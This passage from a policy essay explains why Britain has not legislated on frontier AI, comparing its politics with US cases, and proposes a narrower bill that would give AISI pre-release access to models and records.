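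British campaigners also have fewer officials to turn to. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, supporters of regulation could still try New York, Illinois and Congress, and the OpenAI coalition needed to persuade only two attorneys general. A British government with a majority controls most of the parliamentary timetable, so a reluctant prime minister can hold up a bill indefinitely without voting against it. Campaigners then lack the date to organise around that a veto would give them.

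Ministers have had reasons to wait. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that they had delayed the promised bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. They also want AI companies to invest in Britain, and the most important developers apart from Google DeepMind have their headquarters in the United States. The American government has already blocked these companies' cooperation with AISI once.

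Above all, Britain lacks a politician who stands to lose something by failing to act. Nixon had to worry about Muskie, Trahan faced advertisements in her own state, and OpenAI had $20 billion at risk. No British party leader seems to fear losing an election over frontier AI, despite the 89 percent support for a regulator.

Campaigners could make it easier for ministers to act by asking for less than the ban on superintelligence proposed in Alex Sobel's bill. AISI already has staff and money, so a bill would only need to give it the right to examine models and records before a release, and set fines for developers that refuse. Burnham has called for independent checks on developers, so he would find such a bill hard to oppose in principle.
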